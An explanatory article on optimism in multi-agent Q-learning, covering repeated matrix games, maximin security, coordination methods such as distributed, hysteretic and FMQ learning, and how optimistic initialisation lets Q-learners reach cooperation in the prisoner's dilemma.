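# Optimism with a safety fallback in multi-agent Q-learning

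## What problem does a learner face when it does not know whether others will cooperate?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside other learners. In Q-learning, one of its oldest methods, a learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. This works well for a single learner in a stable environment, but it often gives poor results among other learners, partly because the outcomes with the best payoffs for everyone can also expose a player to loss if the others don't cooperate. One family of methods starts the value estimates high, so the learner looks for good joint outcomes even where they carry risk, and has the learner switch to a strategy with a guaranteed payoff if the search fails.

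A very small game is enough to show the difficulty. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, give a "row player" these payoffs:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Row sees which action Column takes but never sees what Column earns, and the four numbers fit at least three quite different games:

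| Joint action | Row's payoff | Column's payoff if competitive | Column's payoff if interests are shared | Column's payoff if interests are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a, d | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| b, c | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| b, d | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In the competitive game the two payoffs always add up to one. Column does better with c whatever Row does, so Row can do no better than play a and get 0.3. In the game with shared interests, both players want a and d, which gives each of them 1.0, and Row should play a consistently enough that Column can rely on it. The mixed game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has an action that gives it a higher payoff in any single round (a for Row, c for Column), but if both use it they get 0.3 and 0.4, while b and d would give them 0.7 and 0.6. Row has reason to try b here, even though a gives it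 more whichever action Column chooses, because Column has no reason to play d if it gets nothing in return.

Suppose Row has been playing action a for a while and averages 0.3. In the competitive game, that is the most Row can get against a competent opponent. In the game with shared interests, it is less than a third of what is available, and Column has not yet learned to coordinate. In the mixed game, it is less than half of what a compromise would give Row, and Row would have to give something up to reach that compromise. Row cannot distinguish these cases using only its own payoffs. Column's behaviour provides some information, but Column may be learning too, and part of what it does is a reaction to Row.

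### Repeated games and the Q-learning update

In a repeated matrix game, the same players face the same payoff table every round. They simultaneously choose one action each from a finite list, and the combination of actions determines everyone's payoff. Crandall and Goodrich assume that the game lasts for a large, unknown number of rounds, and they scale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

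A strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions: pure if it puts all the weight on one action, mixed otherwise. In a repeated game the distribution can also depend on what happened earlier, in the simplest case on the previous round's joint action. Write $r_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when it plays $\pi_i$ and the others play $\pi_{-i}$. A best response is a strategy that maximises this quantity with the others' strategies held fixed:

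$$\pi_i^* = \arg\max_{\pi_i} r_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

When every player is playing a best response to the rest, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

Two standard games make this concrete. In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. In the stag hunt each either takes a risk that pays only if the other takes it too, or plays safe. The payoffs to one player are:

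| Game | Both cooperate (or take the risk) | Only this player does | Only the other does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defection is the best response to whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The stag hunt has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both players take the risk and one where both play safe. If the other player takes the risk with probability $q$, then taking it earns $q$ on average and playing safe earns $0.5 + 0.25q$. The risk is therefore worth taking only when $q$ exceeds two thirds, which is a lot of confidence to have in a stranger.

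A Q-learner does not reason about equilibria at all. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each state $s$, where in a repeated game the state can be the last joint action. After each round it changes one entry:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a') - Q_t(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the payoff just received and $s'$ is the state that follows. The maximum is the learner's current estimate of the best value it can get from $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less, so a steady payoff of $v$ per round is worth $v/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The expression in parentheses is the gap between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one in the table, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the learner closes.

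In the prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, steady mutual cooperation is worth 6 and steady mutual defection is worth 2. Suppose a learner that values cooperating at 6 cooperates, and the other player defects. The learner receives 0 and moves to a state whose best action it values at, say, 2. Its value for cooperating then falls to $6 + 0.1(0 + 1.8 - 6) = 5.58$.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. It also requires a fixed world, in which the average reward and the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and action. Watkins and Dayan imagine each past experience written on a card, and show that the learner's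 current values are exactly the optimal values of an artificial process that replays cards from the deck. In a fixed world, the averages over the cards approach those of the real world as the deck grows, so the learned values approach the correct ones.

With a second learner in the game there is no fixed average for the cards to approach. The expected payoff of action $a$ in state $s$ is now

$$\sum_{b} \pi_{-i}^{t}(b \mid s)\, r_i(a,b),$$

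where $b$ runs over the other player's actions, and the other player's strategy carries a time index. Old cards record results against a strategy that the other player has since dropped. Even a player that freezes its own strategy will find its expected return drifting as the others update, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes.

Learning can still succeed without the proof. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) lists convergence results for learners that see only their own rewards and actions in two-player games that are either zero-sum or partnerships, but none for games with more players. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier findings that learning can be chaotic even between two players and usually does not converge as the number of players grows, though its own experiments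 converged with 200 agents when each interacted with only a few others. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied two Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma and never stop exploring or lower their learning rates. The pair keeps moving between combinations of strategies, so they measure the share of time it spends in cooperative ones, which is more than half for some settings.

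Some versions of Q-learning build game theory into the update, which can help a good deal. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes an experiment on a grid game with a single equilibrium. Nash-Q, which computes an equilibrium at every update, converged in every trial, while independent Q-learning converged in 20 percent of them. But Nash-Q requires every learner to observe the others' rewards, and Row does not have that information.

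### What a player can guarantee itself

If the learner cannot trust its estimates, it would help to have a number that does not depend on them. The maximin value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

$$v_i^{MM} = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{a_{-i}} r_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})$$

The player picks its maximin strategy, which is the one that gives it the highest payoff if the others respond with the actions that hurt it most.

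In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability $p$ earns $0.2(1-p)$ against a defector and $1 - 0.4p$ against a cooperator. The payoff against a defector is always lower, and it is highest at $p = 0$, so the maximin strategy is to defect and the maximin value is 0.2. In the stag hunt, a player who takes the risk with probability $p$ earns $0.5(1-p)$ against a safe player and $0.75 + 0.25p$ against a risk-taker. The payoff against a safe player is always lower and is also highest at $p = 0$, so the maximin strategy is to play safe and the maximin value is 0.5. Both strategies are pure, but in some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, the maximin strategy is to randomise.

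### Why one-shot equilibrium is too low a target

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that always moves towards a best response to the other player's current behaviour will end up defecting. A learner built to have no regret will too. No regret means that in the long run it does at least as well as the best single strategy would have done against the moves the other player actually made. Constant defection would have scored higher against those moves, whatever they were, but the comparison ignores that the other player might have responded to it with different moves. Both learners can reach the one-shot equilibrium and collect 0.2 a round, which is no more than the maximin value.

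Repetition makes much better equilibria possible. By the folk theorem, as stated in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013), any long-run average payoffs that are both feasible and enforceable result from some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Payoffs are feasible if some weighted average of the cells in the payoff table produces them. In a two-player game, they are enforceable if each player gets at least its maximin value.

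The players follow a sequence of joint actions that yields the desired average payoffs. If one deviates, the other permanently switches to a strategy that limits the deviator to its maximin value. The deviator may gain for a round, but its long-run average cannot exceed what it was already getting.

Sustaining cooperation also requires players who discount the future to be patient enough. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating forever is worth $0.6/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting once and suffering mutual defection afterwards is worth $1 + 0.2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. Two such players can therefore sustain a payoff of 0.6 each per round, three times the one-shot equilibrium payoff.

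In the earlier paper *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, Crandall and Goodrich (2005) conclude from this that learners should aim for profitable equilibria of the repeated game. One of their examples is Shapley's game, in which each player has three actions. Players average one third each at the one-shot equilibrium, which is to play at random, but one half each if they take turns winning.

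But the folk theorem allows too many outcomes to be a good guide to what to learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, it allows average payoffs of 0.6 each, 0.2 each, or about 0.87 for one player and 0.2 for the other. Limiting the players' memory reduces the number of possible outcomes but can still leave more than one. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) considers Q-learners that remember one round and play against copies of themselves. Depending on the payoffs and the discount factor, the learning rule has up to three resting points: constant defection and two cooperative strategies that answer defection with defection. When there is more than one, a learner may converge to the wrong one.

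A common yardstick for a good outcome comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash asked what two rational bargainers should agree on, and required among other things that no other available outcome be better for both, that a symmetric situation give a symmetric answer, and that removing options the bargainers would not have chosen leave the answer unchanged. Only one rule fits: choose the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they get without cooperation. Crandall and Goodrich take the maximin values as the no-cooperation point, so the Nash bargaining solution becomes

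$$v^{NBS} = \arg\max_{c} \prod_{j} \left(c_j - v_j^{MM}\right),$$

where $c$ ranges over the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its maximin value. In the prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation scores $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. Taking turns at exploiting each other yields 0.5 apiece and scores 0.09, and the lopsided arrangement scores zero because one player gains nothing. In the stag hunt the solution is for both to take the risk. An outside observer who knows both payoff tables can compute all this. Row cannot, so for Row the solution is a standard for judging results afterwards.

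### Security, coordination and cooperation

Crandall and Goodrich require a successful learner to have three properties. Security means its long-run average payoff against any other player is at least its maximin value. Coordination means it comes close to the Nash bargaining solution when interests are shared, and cooperation means it does so when interests conflict. The last two properties apply only to some class of partners, because no learner can reach a compromise with a player that never compromises.

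A learner can guarantee itself a secure payoff by always playing its maximin strategy, but it then gives up 0.4 a round in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 in the stag hunt whenever the other player would have cooperated. To find out whether the other player would cooperate, the learner has to risk cooperating itself. A failed attempt earns 0, which is 0.2 less than defection guarantees in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 less than the safe action guarantees in the stag hunt. The learner can infer little from one attempt, because the other player may still be experimenting. A learner that retreats at the first loss also looks like a defector to its partner, and two such learners can settle on 0.2 each even though both would have kept cooperating once cooperation started.

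The properties also require different styles of play. A partner trying to coordinate needs to see consistent behaviour, while an opponent in rock, paper, scissors will exploit it. Row does not know which it is facing. Crandall and Goodrich reviewed thirteen existing algorithms, judging coordination and cooperation by how each played against a copy of itself. Most had no more than one of the three properties, and plain Q-learning had none. Only one, Manipulator, had all three, and it has to know the other players' payoffs.

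A learner can risk some losses and still be secure because security concerns the long-run average. If it had to do at least as well as its maximin value in every round, it could never risk cooperating in either game. Over a long game, a limited loss has little effect on the average. A hundred failed attempts to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma lose 20 points in total, or 0.002 a round over 10,000 rounds, and the average loss keeps shrinking as play continues. Crandall and Goodrich's algorithm, M-Qubed, accepts a limited loss of this kind to look for cooperation.

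## How do optimistic estimates find the best outcome when interests are shared?

When all players receive the same payoff, nobody gains by exploiting anyone else. The players only have to find the best joint action and settle on it, but ordinary Q-learning often fails even at this. Claus and Boutilier introduced a small example, the climbing game, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Two players choose among three actions, and both receive the number in the resulting cell:

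| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| **Row plays b** | -30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to play a. Early in learning, though, Column is still trying things out. If it picks each action equally often, Row's three actions earn on average

$$\frac{11-30+0}{3}\approx-6.3,\qquad \frac{-30+7+6}{3}\approx-5.7,\qquad \frac{0+0+5}{3}\approx 1.7.$$

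A learner that ranks actions by their average payoff picks c. If both players do this, they get 5, the lowest payoff among the three outcomes in which their actions match. Action c is also Row's maximin strategy, since its payoff is never below 0.

This is called action shadowing, or relative overgeneralisation in many recent papers. A good action looks bad because its average payoff includes rounds in which the other player did not match it. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives a formal definition, in which an outcome shadows an equilibrium if a player who deviates alone from the equilibrium can get less than the lowest payoff any player can get by deviating alone from the other outcome. Here, "both play c" shadows "both play a" because deviating alone from "both play a" can bring -30, while deviating alone from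 "both play c" never brings less than 0.

Learners that reach c may still improve a little. With Column on c, Row gains by moving to b, which pays 6, and then Column gains by moving to b too, which pays 7. They stop there because a player who switches to a alone gets -30. Action a beats c on average for Row only if Row expects Column to play a at least 61 percent of the time, assuming Column splits the rest evenly between b and c. *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007) reports that two plain Q-learners ended on the best joint action in only 12.1 percent of 3,000 trials.

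### Ranking actions by their best result

The averages are misleading because they mix up what an action is worth with how well the other player has learned so far. One way round this is to rank each action by the best result it can produce:

$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $Q$ on the right is the value of a full joint action. For Row this gives 11, 7 and 5, and for Column 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a.

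A player that cannot see the others' actions can still learn these numbers. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) proposed in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, an estimate may rise but never fall:

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow\max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r+\gamma\max_{u}Q_i(s',u)\right\}$$

This update is optimistic: the learner learns more from good results than from bad ones, as if the others will do their part. Suppose Row's estimate for a starts at -30. A round that pays 0 raises it to 0, a round that pays 11 raises it to 11, and any later payoff of -30 leaves it at 11. Row in effect attributes the loss to a mistake or an experiment by Column. The estimates have to start at the lowest possible payoff, the reverse of optimistic initialisation, because an estimate that started too high would stay too high.

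Players who know the right values can still fail to coordinate. In the penalty game, two players again choose among three actions. Both get 10 if they both play a or both play c, 2 if they both play b, and a penalty, say -100, if one plays a and the other c. Every other combination gives 0. Actions a and c both have a best result of 10, so two players who choose between them independently match only half the time. In Matignon and colleagues' 2007 experiment, the optimistic update on its own succeeded in 50.6 percent of trials.

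Lauer and Riedmiller's full algorithm therefore also stores a chosen action for each state and replaces it only when another action's estimate becomes strictly higher. The first time both players happen to play a, they both receive 10 and adopt a in the same round. If they later happen to play c together, the 10 they get is no higher than their estimate for a, so neither switches. Matignon and colleagues report in their survey that, with this addition, distributed Q-learning found a best joint action in every trial of both games.

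The algorithm's convergence proof requires that all players receive the same rewards, that each observes the full state, and that the learner keeps its values in a table. Rewards and transitions must also be deterministic, so that a given joint action in a given state always has the same result. The stored action is required too. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that without it the values converge but the players may still fail to coordinate. Finally, the players must explore enough to find the best joint action.

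Under these conditions, each estimate rises to the value of the action when everyone else responds as well as possible, and stops there because no better outcome occurs. The players end up with the same values as a single central learner, using much less memory. With seven players and six actions each, the separate tables together hold 42 numbers per state, while a table of joint actions holds $6^7$, or 279,936.

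### When a good result was only luck

If the 7 in the climbing game is replaced with a payoff of 14 or 0 at even odds, the average is still 7, so both players should still choose a. But the first time they both play b and draw the 14, each raises its estimate for b to 14 and never lowers it. Since 14 is more than 11, they settle on b and earn 4 less per round on average than they would with a. Even if the 14 came up only once in a thousand rounds, they would still settle on b, just later. Distributed Q-learning found the best joint action in 7 percent of trials of this version.

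The optimistic update treats every lower-than-expected reward as the result of the partner's action. This is correct for the -30, which stops occurring once Column learns, but wrong for the 0, which persists. A learner that sees only its own actions and rewards cannot directly distinguish the two cases. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a general pattern in which solving one coordination problem often leaves learners vulnerable to another.

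Hysteretic Q-learning, the method that Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, is a compromise. It lowers estimates after bad results, but more slowly than it raises them after good ones:

$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{u}Q_i(s',u)-Q_i(s,a_i),\qquad Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta\ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta<0\end{cases}\qquad (\beta<\alpha)$$

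Their experiments on these two games used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. When Column plays at random, Row's estimate $x$ for action a settles roughly where the rises and falls cancel out, at $0.1(11-x)=0.01\,[x+(x+30)]$, which gives about 6.7. The same calculation gives 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, so Row ranks a first even before Column has learned anything. In the original climbing game, the method found the best joint action in 99.5 percent of trials.

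The version with the 14-or-0 payoff is harder. If both players have settled on b, the estimate for b converges to the solution of $0.1(14-x)=0.01x$, about 12.7, which is still above 11. To bring it below 11, $\beta$ would have to be more than 3/11 of $\alpha$. But for Row to rank a above c against a random partner, $\beta$ has to be less than a fifth of $\alpha$. No ratio meets both conditions, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the players happen to play a together before they settle on b, which depends on how they explore.

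Lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, changes the degree of optimism over time instead. While the partner is still experimenting, most bad results say little about the action, so the learner mostly ignores them. Later it takes them seriously. One way to write the rule is

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,\delta\quad\text{always if } \delta\ge 0,\ \text{and with probability } 1-\ell(a) \text{ if } \delta<0,$$

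where the leniency $\ell(a)$ starts near 1 and falls each time the learner chooses a. By the end the estimates are ordinary averages, so a 14-or-0 payoff counts as 7. The weak point is the timing. If leniency runs out before the partner has settled, action shadowing returns. If it lasts too long, lucky results mislead the learner in the meantime. Matignon and colleagues left the method out of their survey's experiments because they found its parameters too difficult to tune.

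Another approach is to measure how often an action delivers its best result. Kapetanakis and Kudenko devised the idea, and Matignon and colleagues refined it into recursive FMQ (for "frequency maximum Q-value"). The learner keeps both the average $Q(a)$ and the best payoff $Q_{\max}(a)$, and it ranks actions by

$$E(a)=(1-F(a))\,Q(a)+F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a),$$

where $F(a)$ is the recent frequency of the best payoff. With both players on b, the random payoff gives $0.5\times7+0.5\times14=10.5$. With both on a the best payoff comes every time and the score is 11, so a wins, though not by much.

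The survey compared these methods over 500 trials each, with the exploration settings that worked best for each method. The last column is a version in which every cell pays one of two amounts at even odds:

| Method | Penalty game (-100) | Climbing game | Climbing game, 7 replaced by 14 or 0 | Climbing game, all payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
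| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

These results are best cases. Plain Q-learning reached 97 percent in the penalty game with a well-chosen schedule for reducing exploration, but other schedules gave between 0 and 85 percent. Recursive FMQ has the best results, but it only works in games with a single state.

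Optimism also has a drawback that success rates do not show. A learner that never lowers an estimate will keep repeating a risky move that worked once. In one of the survey's larger tests, two predators chase a prey on a grid where moves sometimes go astray. A capture earns 10, and both predators lose 50 if they collide or if one attacks without the other's support, so each penalty cancels five captures. After training, the distributed Q-learners made about 25 captures per 1,000 steps and the hysteretic ones about 40. Over the last 1,000 trials, the distributed learners incurred 6,109 penalties, the hysteretic ones 3,333, and the plain Q-learners, which caught the fewest prey, 2,325.

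### Optimism with neural networks

In games with too many states for a table, a neural network has to estimate the values, which adds another source of overestimation. The network's estimates contain errors, and the update takes the maximum over several of them, which tends to select estimates that are too high. Ordinary Q-learning corrects these errors when results are worse than estimated, but an optimistic learner corrects them slowly or not at all. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observed this when they trained a hysteretic deep Q-network on Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. The most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst scores.

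Zhao and colleagues' own method moves the optimism out of the value estimates. In a policy-gradient method, a network directly sets the probability of each action. Training raises or lowers that probability according to the action's advantage $A$, which is how much better the action did than the learner expected from that state. Zhao and colleagues replace $A$ with $\max(A,0)$, so good results make an action more likely, but bad results do not directly make it less likely. The value network still learns from all the data, so its estimates do not inflate in the same way.

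They added this change to MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent method, and ran the climbing game for 25 rounds at a time. The optimistic version earned 275, or 11 a round. Plain MAPPO earned 175, or 7 a round, which is the payoff at which the step-by-step improvement described above gets stuck. A related method, HATRPO, earned 150, or 6 a round, one step short of that point. In the penalty game, with penalties from -25 to -100, the optimistic version earned 10 a round and the others earned 2.

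Zhao and colleagues also tested larger problems, including simulated robots whose joints are divided among several learners. Over 19 tasks, their method beat strong competitors on 13 and matched them on the rest. On a four-legged robot shared by two learners, it scored 6,104, against 308 for FACMAC, an earlier method with an optimistic element. On a two-legged running robot, also shared by two learners, the scores were much closer, at 6,500 against 5,069. Learning on the robot tasks was slower at first because the method discards the information in bad results. Zhao and colleagues prove that the new update leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this does not guarantee that learners reach it. They leave random rewards to future work.

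In *Optimistic Value Instructors for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues use optimism only during training. Each player gets an "instructor", a separate network that learns optimistic values for that player's actions with the hysteretic rule. A central network that takes everyone's actions as input supplies the targets, which keeps the instructors' errors from feeding back into their own training. The instructors' suggestions then correct the values the team uses, either by giving more weight to the suggested joint actions or by moving each player's policy closer to its instructor's.

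In a game with payoffs of 8 for the best match, 6 for two others and -12 for a failed attempt at the best, two versions of the method gave instructor estimates of 8.00 and 7.99 for the best action. QMIX, a standard method for training teams, got stuck at 6. In a game with eight predators and eight prey, where a lone attack brings a penalty of 2 and a joint capture a reward of 10, QMIX did not learn to hunt by itself but solved the task with instructors. In battles from the video game StarCraft, QMIX with instructors beat two other optimistic variants of QMIX on all six maps. Adding instructors to QPLEX, a more flexible method, clearly helped on three maps and made little difference on the other three, where QPLEX may already have been able to find good joint actions. The approach assumes that all the players can be trained together, which is not possible with a stranger.

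MaxMax Q-learning needs no central training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each player learn the range of states that could follow its action, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of what it has seen. The player draws sample states from that range, adds the one that actually occurred, and updates towards the best of them:

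$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow \max_{s'\in\hat S}\left(R_i(s,s')+\gamma\max_{u}Q_i(s',u)\right)$$

Here $\hat S$ is the set of candidate states and $R_i$ is a learned estimate of the reward. A good outcome that the partner has rarely helped bring about can therefore still determine the update. If the best candidate is always within $\epsilon$ of the true best next state, the error in the values is at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for some constant $K$. The analysis assumes deterministic transitions, though Zhu and colleagues report that the method also outperformed the methods it was compared with in a test with randomness.

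MaxMax's advantage grew with the penalty for a failed attempt. In a navigation task, two players had to enter a target area together, and the penalty for entering alone was 0.2. MaxMax averaged -15.7, a hysteretic learner -19.1 and a plain independent learner -30.9. When the penalty rose to 0.5, MaxMax fell only to -18.0, while the hysteretic learner fell to -50.1 and the plain one to -60.3. But on a simulated running robot, MaxMax scored -134.1 and an earlier method, I2Q, scored -135.7, a difference well within the noise.

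When outcomes are random, the right target for an action is the highest *average* result that any of the partner's actions can give, not the highest single result. For action b in the modified climbing game, that target is 7, not 14. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) proves that players learn the optimal joint policy if each update averages over next states using the most favourable of the possible transition probabilities. Each step multiplies the gap to the correct values by at most $\gamma$. Those probabilities are hard to learn while the other players keep changing their behaviour.

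### Optimism as risk-seeking

All these methods set the degree of optimism by a rule of thumb, such as a ratio of learning rates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the theory of risk. They value a state by

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the players' joint policy and $\lambda>0$ sets the appetite for risk. The exponential gives high values extra weight. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the maximum. Plain Q-learning and distributed Q-learning are thus close to the two ends of one scale. The same number is also the best average the players could get if they could shift their behaviour towards better actions and had to pay for every departure from what they do now. The payment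 is $1/\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

With $\lambda=0.15$ and a random partner, the formula gives Row's actions in the climbing game values of about 4.9, 3.8 and 2.1, so action a ranks first. In principle, the formula also avoids overvaluing lucky outcomes, because the exponential applies only to the players' choices and $Q$ averages over chance events in the environment. But a player learning on its own cannot distinguish its partner's choices from chance events. In the decentralised algorithm, it applies the exponential to each reward it receives, and the supporting proof assumes deterministic transitions. When both players stay on b, the estimated value of the 14-or-0 payoff is therefore about 10.1 at $\lambda=0.15$, just below the 11 for a, but about 11.3 at $\lambda=0.25$, which is above it.

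The experiments so far are small. The first used a grid with a safe position and a better one surrounded by penalties, and values were calculated exactly. Risk-seeking learners spent most of their time at the better position, while risk-neutral learners stayed mostly at the safe one. In the second, two players tilted a table to keep a ball centred. The best risk-seeking setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 4.1, so the ball task gives little reason to prefer the risk-seeking method to the hysteretic one. For now, the risk-seeking method's main advantage is that it makes clear what the learners are optimistic about.

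Optimism about a partner also works only if the partner wants the same outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, ranking actions by their best result puts defection first, because defecting against a cooperator earns a reward of 1 and mutual cooperation earns 0.6.

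## Can optimism bring self-interested Q-learners to cooperate?

The optimistic update ranks defection first in the prisoner's dilemma, so two distributed Q-learners end up defecting and get 0.2 each. Because their estimates can't fall, they never switch to cooperating. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested a similar method called Friend-Q, which learns the values of joint actions and then plays its own part in the best one. The game gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. Two Friend-Q learners always defected and got 1 each per round.

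Optimistic initialisation is a different kind of optimism. The learner starts with high estimates, as M-Qubed does, but then updates them in the ordinary way, so bad results lower them. An untried action keeps its high estimate and looks attractive until the learner tries it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players defect, the estimate for defection falls, and eventually cooperation looks better.

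### What the learner has to remember

Optimism helps only if the estimated value of cooperating then stays high, which requires the learner to have some memory. A learner without memory has one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. Defecting earns a higher reward in that round whatever its partner does, and the learner can't represent that its partner might respond in the next one. If the state is the last joint action, the learner has four states and eight estimates, so cooperating after mutual cooperation can have a different value from cooperating after a betrayal.

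The cooperative pattern that matters most here is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. A player repeats its last action if the payoff was good and changes it if the payoff was bad. In practice, it cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects if they did different things. When one player defects against a cooperator, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The punishment lasts one round, so it deters defection only if losing one round of cooperation costs more than the defector gained:

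$$\gamma > \frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}}$$

Here the first letter is the player's own action and the second is the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.4, or 1, so no discount factor satisfies the condition. Permanent punishment (grim trigger) can still sustain cooperation in that game. But it does badly when players explore, because a single experimental defection ends cooperation for a long time.

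These learners also do not settle on tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patient learner facing tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting, so neither has a reason to play tit-for-tat.

Bertrand and colleagues ran their experiments on a game that favors cooperation much more. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation yields 0.9 and mutual defection yields 0.1. The condition above then requires only that $\gamma$ exceed 0.125, and they used 0.6.

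### How the estimates sink

Take two players who share one table of estimates, start out defecting in every state, and never explore. Mutual defection forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.6) = 0.25$ in this game, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one suitable set of starting values, the estimates change as follows:

| | Cooperate after mutual defection | Defect after mutual defection | Cooperate after mutual cooperation | Defect after mutual cooperation |
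|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| After 14 rounds | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| After 22 rounds | 1.17 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| In the long run | 1.23 | 0.79 | 2.25 | 1.43 |

At first both players defect every round, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0.25. After 14 rounds it drops below 0.80, the not yet updated estimate for cooperating, so both players cooperate. But after mutual cooperation they still rate defection higher, at 1.80 against 1.50, so they defect again. For the next eight rounds they alternate between defecting and cooperating. Each defection after mutual cooperation leads to a payoff of 0.1, and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation eventually falls below 1.50. From then on both players cooperate every round, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation rises towards 2.25.

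Bertrand and colleagues prove that this sequence always occurs without exploration if the starting values satisfy

$$\frac{r_{DD}}{1-\gamma} < Q(DD,C) < \frac{r_{DD}+\gamma r_{CC}}{1-\gamma^2} < Q(CC,C) < \frac{r_{CC}}{1-\gamma}$$

and $Q(DD,D)$ is below $Q(CC,C)$. In the example, the three outer and middle limits are 0.25, 1 and 2.25. If $Q(DD,C)$ starts below 0.25, defection never looks worse than cooperation and the players defect forever. The middle limit is the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection. If $Q(CC,C)$ starts below it, the players can get stuck alternating. The upper limit ensures that steady cooperation turns out better than expected, so the players stick with it. In simulations, learners whose starting values broke one of these conditions did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

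The theorem therefore requires moderate optimism. Starting every estimate at the highest possible return, 2.5 in this game, would exceed the upper limit.

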